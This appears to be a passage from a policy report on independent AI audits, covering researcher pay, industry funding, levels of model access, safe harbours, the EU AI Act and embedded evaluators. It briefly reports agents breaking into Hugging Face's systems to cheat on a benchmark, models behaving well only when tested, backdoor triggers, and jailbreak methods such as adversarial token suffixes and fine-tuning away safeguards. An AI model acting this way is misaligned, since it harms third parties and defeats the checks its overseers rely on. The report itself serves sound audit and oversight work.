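An audit needs skilled people as well as computing power. The simple 30,000-reply test costs about $1,200 in fees, but someone first has to decide what to ask, and if the test concerns dangerous chemistry advice, that person should be a chemist. A chemist also has to read the suspicious replies, because to anyone else a confident wrong recipe looks much like a working one. Machine-learning engineers connect the test to the model, keep thousands of requests running and, when the model is an agent, build the mock computer system it works in. They also have to get the best performance out of the model, because a badly configured model may fail at something it can do, and the auditor would then report that a danger is absent. A statistician works out how many replies the team needs, how often its marking software makes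 mistakes, and whether a difference between two models could be due to chance.

A team of two engineers, two subject experts and a statistician would cost a university about $1.26 million a year, assuming salaries of $180,000 each plus 40% for benefits and overheads. That is as much as a thousand of the simple tests would cost. One per cent of the resources in the American task force's plan, $3.75 million a year, would pay for about three such teams, if enough people would work for that salary.

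### Where AI researchers go

Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went to companies in 2020. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the peak at 77% in 2022 and the share in 2024 at 65%. The share fell even though companies hired slightly more of these graduates, 288 in 2024 compared with 280 in 2022, while university hires rose from 79 to 145. Governments hired nine in 2024, more than in any other year since 2010.

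Stanford HAI sees these figures as evidence against a "brain drain", but newer data are less reassuring. They come from the Computing Research Association's yearly survey, which is also the source of Stanford HAI's numbers, and they cover all computing PhDs awarded in the United States, not only those in AI. Among graduates whose jobs were known, industry's share fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025. Academia's share dropped seven points in 2025, to 33.1%. Some of this may be noise, because departments did not know where more than a quarter of the 2025 graduates had gone. Some academic jobs are also postdoctoral posts of a year or two, after which the graduate may still move to a company.

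Professors leave for companies less often than the debate suggests. In the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, retirements made up 39% of the departures that departments reported for 2025, moves to other academic posts 38%, and moves to industry 7.5%. Universities seem to lose more people at the hiring stage. About a quarter of attempted tenure-track hires failed, and 46% of departments with an unfilled post gave rejected offers as the main reason, compared with 21% that gave a lack of qualified candidates. Some of the people who rejected offers presumably chose another university. The survey covers all of computing, so losses in AI could be worse, and a professor on long leave at a company may not count as a departure.

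The supply of recruits will probably shrink too. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* found that new doctoral enrolments in computer science fell 15% in a year, which should mean fewer graduates starting around 2030.

Pay explains much of this, although the best-known comparison overstates the gap between universities and industry. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, a Stanford policy brief (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024), compares an average of $113,000 for an American computer science professor with $335,000 in total pay for AI research scientists at companies such as Meta. The professors' figure is low. According to the Computing Research Association, the median assistant professor earned $129,000 at a public university and $147,000 at a private one in July 2025, and the median full professor earned $201,000 and $230,000. Those salaries traditionally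 cover nine months, and many professors add summer pay from grants. A company therefore offers a new assistant professor perhaps two and a half times as much, and a senior professor one and a half times as much.

The gap is much wider for the most sought-after people. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reported that a star student with no professional experience left a PhD at the University of Chicago for a "high six-figure" offer from ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Even at $335,000, with the same overheads, the $3.75 million would pay for eight auditors instead of fifteen.

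Klyman and colleagues write that researchers also move to industry for computing power, since academics with any access to chips typically have between one and eight. If they are right, public compute would help keep staff.

### What might keep them

Canada has the best-known scheme of research chairs. Since 2000 the Canada Research Chairs programme has paid universities C$200,000 a year for each established researcher and C$100,000 for each promising younger one, in every discipline. Evaluations in the programme's tenth year and in 2016 found it broadly effective at attracting and keeping researchers, but they drew partly on surveys and interviews with chairholders and universities, who had an interest in a favourable result. The government left the amounts unchanged for two decades, while inflation cut their value by about 30%. A 2017 review of Canadian science recommended a plan to revive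 recruitment from abroad.

The larger chair is worth roughly US$145,000, which would close the gap between a senior professor's salary and $335,000 if the university spent all of it on pay. The smaller one would close only about a third of the gap for an assistant professor. Chairs therefore help younger researchers least, the group companies hire most.

Joint appointments, in which a professor keeps a university post while a company pays for part of the week, have become more common. *Irresponsible AI* (Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova and colleagues, 2025), a review of industry's influence on the field, links them to conflicts of interest and poorer supervision of students, but measures neither. These appointments keep teachers in universities but are nearly useless for staffing audits, because a professor can't credibly audit the company or its rivals. Sharing professors with a government testing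 body would avoid this problem, and the US Intergovernmental Personnel Act already lets a federal agency borrow a university researcher for up to four years and reimburse the university. The researcher still earns a professor's salary, so the arrangement gives government access to researchers but doesn't raise their pay.

Special government pay scales would directly narrow the pay gap with industry. The ordinary US federal scale stops a little below $200,000. Congress lets banking regulators set their own higher scales to compete with banks, and it could give an AI testing body the same freedom. Raising the pay of 50 people from $180,000 to $300,000 would cost only $6 million a year before overheads. The evidence that higher scales work comes mostly from the banking regulators, and it doesn't separate the effect of pay from the state of the job market in finance. Klyman and colleagues also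 think researchers go where the large computers are, and higher pay would not supply those.

Fellowships usually bring people into government for a year or two. Klyman and colleagues suggest the State Department's language programme as a model for AI. They credit it with training thousands of students in skills for public service, but that figure doesn't show how many stayed. The CyberCorps scheme goes further by paying for cybersecurity degrees in return for an equal period of government work, but it depends on there being vacancies. A federal hiring freeze in 2025 left some graduates struggling to find qualifying jobs, and the scholarship can turn into a loan if they don't find one.

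Immigration probably affects the number of available researchers more than anything else does. Stanford HAI reports that 55% of the people who earned American PhDs in AI software subjects in 2024 were not US residents, and it expects their numbers to fall because the government has revoked student visas and discouraged foreign students. The Computing Research Association lists visa problems among the likely causes of a 26% fall in computer science master's enrolment. Most foreign graduates want to stay, or at least stay at first. About 93% of all 2025 computing PhDs whose location was known took their first job in the United States. Universities can sponsor skilled-worker visas outside the annual cap that limits companies, which gives them an advantage in hiring. But federal jobs generally require citizenship, so easier visas would help university audits more than government testing.

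### What company money does to research

Researchers who stay in universities may still depend on companies for money. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. It identifies funders from the papers' acknowledgements, whereas most earlier studies looked at where the authors worked. Although the title refers to Big Tech, the study counts any funder that was neither public nor non-profit as a company. The company-funded share rose from under 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, when the data end.

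| Funding acknowledged | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h5-index | h5-index ÷ papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 | 12% |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 | 4% |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 | 2% |

The h5-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* papers from the past five years have at least *h* citations each. The percentages in the last column match this index divided by the number of papers, although Gnewuch and Ruas present them as the share of papers with high citation impact. This ratio favours small groups because the index grows more slowly than the number of papers. If the index grows with the square root of the number of papers, a group with a fifth as many papers scores more than twice as high even when its papers are no better cited. The medians are a safer guide and show company-funded papers with about twice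 the citations of publicly funded ones.

A link between company funding and citations doesn't show that the money caused the citations. Companies may choose groups that were already successful, and some company papers introduce tools, such as PyTorch, that thousands of others then cite. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and take it to explain 13.3% of the variation, but the share explained is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2%.

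The findings on insularity and recency are weaker than the paper's title implies. Company-funded papers cite other company-funded papers two percentage points more than average, but publicly funded and unfunded papers favour their own kind even more. Company-funded papers cite work that is 4.79 years old on average, against 5.03 years for unfunded papers, a difference of about three months. The ten most-cited fields receive 77% of company-funded papers' citations and 72% of unfunded papers' citations. These differences all point towards somewhat narrower research, but the age gap is too small to base policy on.

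The questions researchers ask matter more for audits. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024), which Ahmed co-wrote, examined what companies publish on the ethical and social effects of AI. Of 519 companies that had published AI research between 2010 and 2022, 34.5% had published research on these effects. From 2018 to 2022, the share of papers with an industry author rose from 29% to 37% at leading general AI conferences, but stayed between about 20% and 23% at the three leading conferences on responsible AI. Companies wrote more about explaining models' decisions and improving their accuracy, and less about human rights, accountability and environmental costs. Their patents seldom cited responsible-AI research.

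The study classified papers automatically, and two other classification methods gave the same pattern. Its main limitation is that it counts only peer-reviewed work, so it misses months of testing by a company that publishes the results only on its own website or not at all. IBM, Google and Microsoft published at rates comparable to those of elite universities. People with industry affiliations co-wrote half of the 50 most-cited papers from the three responsible-AI conferences, far above their share of papers. Companies therefore have a large influence on the part of the field most likely to criticise them. Whether this is encouraging or worrying depends on what their researchers are allowed to publish.

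Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues report that seven of the twelve NeurIPS board members in 2025 had corporate affiliations, and that large technology companies have sponsored the main machine-learning conferences and also FAccT, the leading conference on fairness and accountability. They argue that this influence pushes research towards ever-larger general-purpose systems. Their argument is plausible, but it comes from a short workshop paper that selects literature to support a position, and many academics would surely have found large language models interesting without any sponsorship.

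### Auditors who depend on the companies

Industry funding creates a more specific problem for audits, because the donor is also the company being audited. Suppose a university group tests a company's model with $100,000 of that company's credits. The company can see which group is sending the queries, and it doesn't need to complain about a result, because a group that hopes for a renewal may drop the most awkward test without being asked. Research grants create a similar dependence, as do cloud credits from a provider that also sells models. Acknowledgements seldom record this support fully. Gnewuch and Ruas note that authors sometimes omit funders and that support can take the form of computing power, data or access to models, so their 9% is a minimum.

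Job prospects may influence auditors more than grants do. Most AI PhD students will go on to work for companies, and some will have audited their future employers. If a student believes a damaging report would cut their chance of getting a job by ten percentage points, and the job pays $200,000 a year more than the alternative, writing the report has an expected cost to them of $20,000 a year.

Evidence from finance on whether such incentives change behaviour is mixed. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found in 2016 that credit-rating analysts had been more generous to companies that later hired them. Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later left to defend clients against it had generally been tougher enforcers, perhaps because toughness showed employers their skill. An AI auditor who finds a serious fault may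 likewise become more employable. The effect on auditors probably depends on whether companies want to hire people who find faults, which can change with a company's fortunes.

The case for accepting company money is that much of the work would otherwise not happen. Timnit Gebru's career offers evidence for and against this position. While she worked at Microsoft, she and Buolamwini audited face-recognition systems, including Microsoft's own. Google later reportedly dismissed her after she co-wrote the critique of large language models, though Google says it accepted her resignation. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues recommend refusing company money, among other responses, but this is easier for a professor with a large public grant than for a student without one.

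Most researchers with outside funding do not depend mainly on companies. In Gnewuch and Ruas's data, public and non-profit bodies funded five times as many papers as companies did. Model credits for simple tests are also cheap enough for public funders to replace entirely, but replacing company support is harder for work that needs large numbers of chips.

Where company money remains, a public or non-profit body can stand between the donor and the researcher. The Health Effects Institute in Boston has done this for air pollution research since 1980, funded about equally by the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. When industry disputed a Harvard study linking fine particles to early deaths, the institute commissioned a reanalysis, which largely confirmed the result in 2000. An equivalent for AI would collect credits from several companies, commit them for several years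 and choose the projects itself. Donors would have no say over publication. Klyman and colleagues propose similar government-backed institutions, which would obtain companies' computing power and data while protecting academic freedom.

Job offers need different rules. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) studied companies' influence on regulators, including through former policymakers who go to work for AI companies, and drew on the experience of tobacco and other industries to suggest binding conflict-of-interest rules. For audits, the simplest rule would require auditors to disclose job negotiations with a company they are auditing and withdraw from that audit. A stronger rule would make auditors wait before joining a company they audited. American law already imposes a version of this on financial auditors who take senior finance jobs with their clients.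 Applying a waiting period to every graduate student who helps with a test would close off the best-paid jobs in the field and drive people away from auditing. It makes more sense for the few people who sign the report, provided someone pays them while they wait.

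## Outside researchers' access to company models

Most of the leading models run only on machines that their developers control, so even a funded, independent auditor needs the developer's permission to test them. The developer decides who may use a model, how closely they may examine it and when to close their account. Public funding for chips does not change the developer's control over access.

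Much of the current debate starts from a 2024 paper by Casper, Ezell and colleagues. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* reported that, as far as the public knew, outside audits of leading models had relied mainly on black-box access, which lets an auditor only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. The paper called for auditors to also have white-box access, which lets them inspect and alter the model's internals, and access to the company's data, code and records. Three of its authors worked for Apollo Research, which tests models for signs of deception and stood to gain from better access.

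### What each level of access lets an auditor find out

Anyone with an ordinary account can test how a chatbot treats its customers, for instance whether it gives a teenager dangerous dieting advice. But besides the model, a chatbot includes other components, such as the company's hidden instructions and filters that screen questions and answers. If the chatbot refuses a request, the tester can't tell whether the model or a filter caused the refusal, as Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues pointed out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). The difference matters because a company can switch a filter off for some customers, and a thief who stole the model's weights would not have the filter.

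The programming interface, through which software sends requests to the model, removes some of this wrapping. A tester can write the instructions, often choose a dated version of the model, and automate the 30,000 requests of the earlier example. Some interfaces also return the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely next words, which can save a lot of money. If a model answers a particular question with "yes" once in 10,000 times, a tester needs about a million replies to estimate that rate by counting, but only one if the interface returns the probability. This works only when a word or two is enough to identify the failure, and an interface that lists just the five most likely words may leave out the one the tester needs.

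Black-box testing is enough for many audits. Buolamwini and Gebru used only black-box testing to document bias in commercial face recognition. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. According to the paper, the advantages of this access are that the same tests work on any model design and the results reflect how the system would behave in practice.

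Casper and colleagues agree that such tests are useful but object that testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. For example, someone could train a model to misbehave only when given a particular five-word phrase. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^20 such phrases, too many for testers to find the right one by guessing. A company that knows the test questions can also train its model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

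Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples. An auditor can use it to find out whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only taught the model not to display it. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, so the auditor can also check whether a customer could undo the safeguards. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples for less than $0.20. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the company may have screened out the auditor's examples and seldom explains exactly how its service adjusts the model.

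An auditor who has a model's weights can search for faults much more efficiently. One well-known attack adds 20 meaningless tokens to a forbidden request and keeps swapping them until the model complies. If there are 100,000 tokens to choose from, each step offers two million possible swaps. Through the programming interface, the auditor has to try them one at a time. The weights let the auditor estimate the effect of all two million with a single backward pass through the network, the calculation used in training, and then test a few hundred of the most promising.

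The weights also let researchers study the model's internal activity, for example to see whether it changes when the model appears to recognise a test. This may be the most valuable use of white-box access, because a model that behaved well only under test could pass every black-box audit. But the methods are still immature, and nobody can yet determine a model's aims from its weights.

Even with full access to a model's weights, an auditor needs the training data and the company's records to find out why the model turned out as it did. The auditor may find test questions in the training data, which inflate the model's scores. Internal test results can show that the company knew about a fault before release. But records cover only what somebody wrote down, and a company that chooses which ones to hand over can leave out the awkward ones. Auditors therefore also want to talk to staff.

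### Bans, updates and models that never go on sale

Most outside researchers have the first two levels of access at best, and even that access is insecure. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of the research, such as finding ways around safeguards, that had exposed faults in their models. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), since replaced, also barred customers from trying to "discover the source code or underlying components" of its services. Companies write such terms to stop criminals and competitors, but the terms also prohibit many of the things a careful auditor does.

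Companies don't always enforce the terms, and Longpre and colleagues describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. But they knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest work. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often. It repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, who co-wrote the paper, after he showed that its model would generate images very close to existing films and artworks. He lost his subscription fees each time, and Midjourney made it hard to open new accounts by also blocking credit cards and email addresses.

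This evidence is thin. Longpre and colleagues withheld the details of most cases to protect the people involved, so nobody else can check them. They gathered their other observations from informal talks with colleagues who had chosen to do safety research, which leaves out anyone the terms had frightened off. That group matters most for judging how much research the terms prevent, and its size is unknown.

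Auditors who keep their accounts may still lose access to the model they tested, because companies update their products often and eventually withdraw the dated versions that researchers need to repeat an experiment. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave 500 prime numbers to two versions of GPT-4, released three months apart, and asked whether each number was prime. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. When Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tried other numbers, they found that the March version called almost all of them prime and the June version almost none. Neither version could do the task, but the usual answer had reversed, and an audit of the first version would have misdescribed the second. A funded group could afford to repeat the $1,200 test every month, for $14,400 a year, but it can't buy continuous access to the same version.

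Some of the most important model behaviour happens where customers can't see it. In July 2026, during OpenAI's own testing, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Companies also use some models internally for months before releasing them, or never release them, and outside testers can't buy access to those models.

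### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary commitments to protect researchers who test released models. One is a legal safe harbour, in which a company would promise not to sue anyone doing research in good faith under published rules. The company would treat the research as authorised under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to computers. It would also waive claims under section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which allows lawsuits over bypassing technical protections, and waive the parts of its own terms that forbid the research.

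A legal promise doesn't stop a company from closing an account, so the second commitment is a technical safe harbour. The company would try not to penalise researchers' accounts, would reinstate any it suspended wrongly, and would run an appeals process that outsiders could follow. In return, researchers would report faults promptly, stay away from other people's data and usually wait up to 90 days before publishing the details.

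Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbours for conventional security research, but each reserved "final and sole discretion" over what counted as good faith, which gives a critic little protection. Longpre and colleagues wanted independent bodies to vet researchers instead. A university or the NAIRR could receive a company's API keys, approve its own researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan had already acted as the go-between for researchers who wanted Meta's social media data. Acting as an intermediary would be one of the cheapest things a public research resource could do, since it needs reviewers and some legal advice but no chips. However, a company could still pick friendly partners and exclude its critics.

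More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in 2024 supporting a safe harbor for independent AI evaluation. But legal risk is only part of the problem. That October, the US Copyright Office refused researchers' request for an exemption from section 1201 of the copyright statute, largely because it thought that the companies' control of their own services, not the statute, kept researchers out.

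Later proposals borrow more from computer security, where companies have long invited outsiders to report bugs. In 2025 Longpre and a larger group called for standard reports of AI flaws, company programmes to receive them, and a shared centre to pass on reports of flaws that affect several models. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes for other companies, published a standard safe-harbour statement for AI testing. It protects researchers only when they test the systems of companies that have adopted it.

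OpenAI partly adopted the original proposal. After seeing an early draft, it extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still unclear. The security rules in OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* include the two statutory promises, but they also require researchers to keep a flaw confidential until OpenAI authorises its release, which it aims to do within 90 days. That rule is reasonable for a fault that lets attackers steal customers' data, but poor for a finding that a model gives worse advice to women, where publicity harms only the company. None of the developers that Longpre and colleagues surveyed had adopted the full proposal.

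### What the law can require

Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself, and the Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. It may do so when the documents a company has supplied are not enough to judge whether the company is complying, or to investigate serious risks across the EU from the most capable models. It can demand access through the programming interface or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", which could cover every level of access described above.

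A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the work, which could give university researchers access to company models.

Researchers can't invoke Article 92 of the EU's AI Act themselves, and the Article doesn't require the Commission to publish what it finds. The Article applies to models on the EU market. The Act's preamble exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. The scope of this exemption is debatable, but it weakens the law for internal models, which outsiders know least about. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest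 online platforms, including social media, to study risks to society, but the AI Act has no equivalent.

American law has nothing like Article 92. The CREATE AI Act, which Congress has yet to pass, would include structured access to AI models among the NAIRR's resources, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. Structured access means controlled use of a model beyond the public product, under agreed conditions. The NAIRR is a research service with no regulatory powers, so it could presumably offer only models that companies agreed to supply, as the pilot does with donated credits. It could still bargain for hundreds of projects at once, which a single professor can't do.

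### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the companies offered much deeper access. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedding independent evaluators with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly promised the same. At the end of the month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

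Publication became the main point of dispute. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, quoted two anonymous sources who said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

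Anthropic's eventual terms were fairly generous, at least for one evaluator. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do and investigates incidents. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, another Reuters report, describes the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture (its internal design). Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly object to redactions.

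Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports, and Anthropic may give it more freedom afterwards. An approval rule for newcomers is understandable, but it lets the company block an evaluator's first report, which may determine whether the company invites them back.

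Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture, a consultancy, each expected to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building capacity for embedded evaluation. Anthropic's share alone would be at least $200 million a year, more than fifty times what one per cent of the resources in the American task force's plan would provide. Accenture was an odd first choice, because Anthropic's own conditions for evaluators include financial and operational independence. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has also argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business with a laboratory should do such evaluations.

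OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares OpenAI's four assessors with Anthropic's two non-profit evaluators.

| Evaluator | Company | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
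| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Restricted contact with staff |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and its monitoring | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Studying model internals to monitor and correct training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

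Critics immediately said that this was not what Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the raw reasoning that models write before answering, but OpenAI decides whether to grant further access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. It can't publish anything about the internal-only model, although a board committee at the OpenAI Foundation will receive the full findings. The public findings will therefore cover only models that other researchers can at least partly test.

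The rules on talking to staff may do more damage. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo Research may speak to, and the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots" and noted that no assessor can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, carried by Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards yet exist for this kind of work. That reply will probably not reassure an employee who wants to report a problem quietly.

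Shortly before the programme began, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't determine which account is right. Either way, other staff may become more cautious about dealing with outside evaluators, because Korbak had been the technical contact for two who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

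That investigation is the best available guide to what embedded work can achieve. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit had two days at OpenAI at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had far too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, described the agents' work as often wrong or overconfident. Three people for six days is at most 18 working days on site. Apollo's team of six will be at OpenAI for four months, or about 500 working days in total, which is a great improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to do it, but says that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

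It is too early to judge the results. Apollo will publish two reports and, under its agreement, OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. None of the six arrangements in the table involves a university, which matters for the proposals in *Science*. Transluce accepts only computing and equipment from OpenAI, so it has to find its own money for salaries. Public grants could pay the salaries of university teams working on the same terms, provided that the companies gave them access.

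### Secrecy and security

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. A rival or hostile government that stole a model's weights could run it without safeguards, and the company could not recall them. Some details of dangerous-capability tests would help people trying to cause harm. Companies also fear that evaluators will pass trade secrets to competitors, which is plausible because METR, for example, works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

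The risk that the weights will leak is the one with the best solution. Casper and colleagues describe letting auditors run any analysis they like on the model while it stays on the company's machines, so they can't copy it. Auditors can also work in a secure room, as the embedded evaluators do on company premises. Either way, they can do nearly everything they could do with their own copy of the weights. However, the company sees what the auditors are doing, which is awkward if they are testing whether it has tuned its model to pass the audit.

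Trade secrets are harder to deal with because an auditor may need the information a company most wants to protect in order to judge a risk. For example, if a new design made a model's reasoning harder to monitor, an evaluator without access to the architecture might never learn why. Clubic's French report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* says that Anthropic withholds the architecture for fear of leaks but will generally try to share it, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR has also separated its embedded team from its other researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

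Among other measures, companies have discussed barring evaluators at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would do little harm if it applied only to individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would force METR to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and few others could take its place. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The largest difference is that banks don't choose their examiners or set their terms of work.

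The objection to safe harbours is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would be judged afterwards on what a person did, so someone who misused a model would lose protection. This works for lawsuits but is less convincing for account bans, because a company has to decide whether to block a suspicious user while the requests are still arriving. Vetting by universities would solve this problem for their own staff but leave out independent researchers such as Southen.

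### Studying open-weight models instead

Researchers who lack access to closed models often study open-weight ones. Longpre and colleagues noted that much independent testing used Meta's Llama models, partly because researchers who test a model on their own machines don't risk having an account suspended. Downloading the weights gives them full white-box access and requires no permission beyond a licence.

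Researchers who can get a model's weights still need hardware to run it, which public money can provide. In 2024, NSF gave $9 million to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a facility led by David Bau at Northeastern University. A group would need eleven H100 chips just to load the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters. The facility keeps one copy running for many users. A researcher writes a short program on a laptop that specifies which internal activity to record or change, and the facility runs it while the model processes a text, then returns the results. Because the users share the chips, an experiment costs each of them very little. The same software could in principle give outsiders controlled access to a closed model without releasing its weights, if a company agreed to install it.

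Findings from open-weight models sometimes carry over to closed ones. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used the weights of open models to find strings of tokens that defeated their safeguards, then tried the strings on closed models through the ordinary interfaces. The strings worked more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and about 2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude 2. Auditors can therefore use open models to make good guesses about closed ones, but they still need an account with the company to test those guesses.

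Open-weight models also trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated the gap at about a year in late 2024 and at about three months on average in October 2025. It used different methods for the two estimates, so the gap may not have narrowed as much as they suggest, and the second estimate is now a year old. A three-month gap is small compared with the time a study can take. If a study takes a year, its results describe a model that is 12 months old if it is closed, or 15 months behind the frontier if it is open-weight.

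That calculation starts from the models companies have released. If a company uses a model internally for six months before selling it, the real gap at release is nine months, and nobody outside the company can measure it. The lag matters most for new dangers. A university group studying open-weight models in the summer of 2026 could have learned much about how agents plan and cheat, but it could not have examined the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

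## Government bodies that test frontier models

University groups have little to offer a company in return for access to an unreleased model. Governments have more influence, and since 2023 several have set up bodies that test frontier models before or soon after release. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a well-funded research organisation with no legal power over companies. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work with about an eighth of the money. The European Union's AI Office can demand access and fine companies, but it seems to have done far less testing.

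### Britain and the United States: testing by agreement

Ministers set up the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2023 without an act of Parliament, so they can also move it or close it. It is well funded, reporting a budget of £66 million a year (about $88 million) and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to the AIRR, the UK's public AI supercomputers. It has advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000, far above ordinary civil service pay. A special pay scale would let an American testing body do roughly the same.

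Many of its senior staff used to work for the companies whose models it tests. In mid-2026 its chief technology officer was a former head of OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Testing frontier models would be hard without such people, but they are also the most likely to return to those companies.

UK AISI gets access to models by agreement with the companies that develop them, sometimes before release, but it cannot stop a release. In a 2024 description of its methods, it called itself a secondary check and not a regulator, and said it could not certify any model as safe.

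CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, and it too has no statute of its own. President Biden's administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. President Trump's administration has renamed it twice, and its latest name, given on NIST's web page for the centre, is the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* (CAISSI).

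Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). At the cost assumed earlier for a university audit team, that would pay for about 40 people, with nothing left for chips.

Companies also supply their models to CAISI voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

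Developers often give CAISI a version of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what the model itself can do. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can be done on classified systems. People with the right clearance can check a model's answers about nuclear weapons against secret information, which no university could do.

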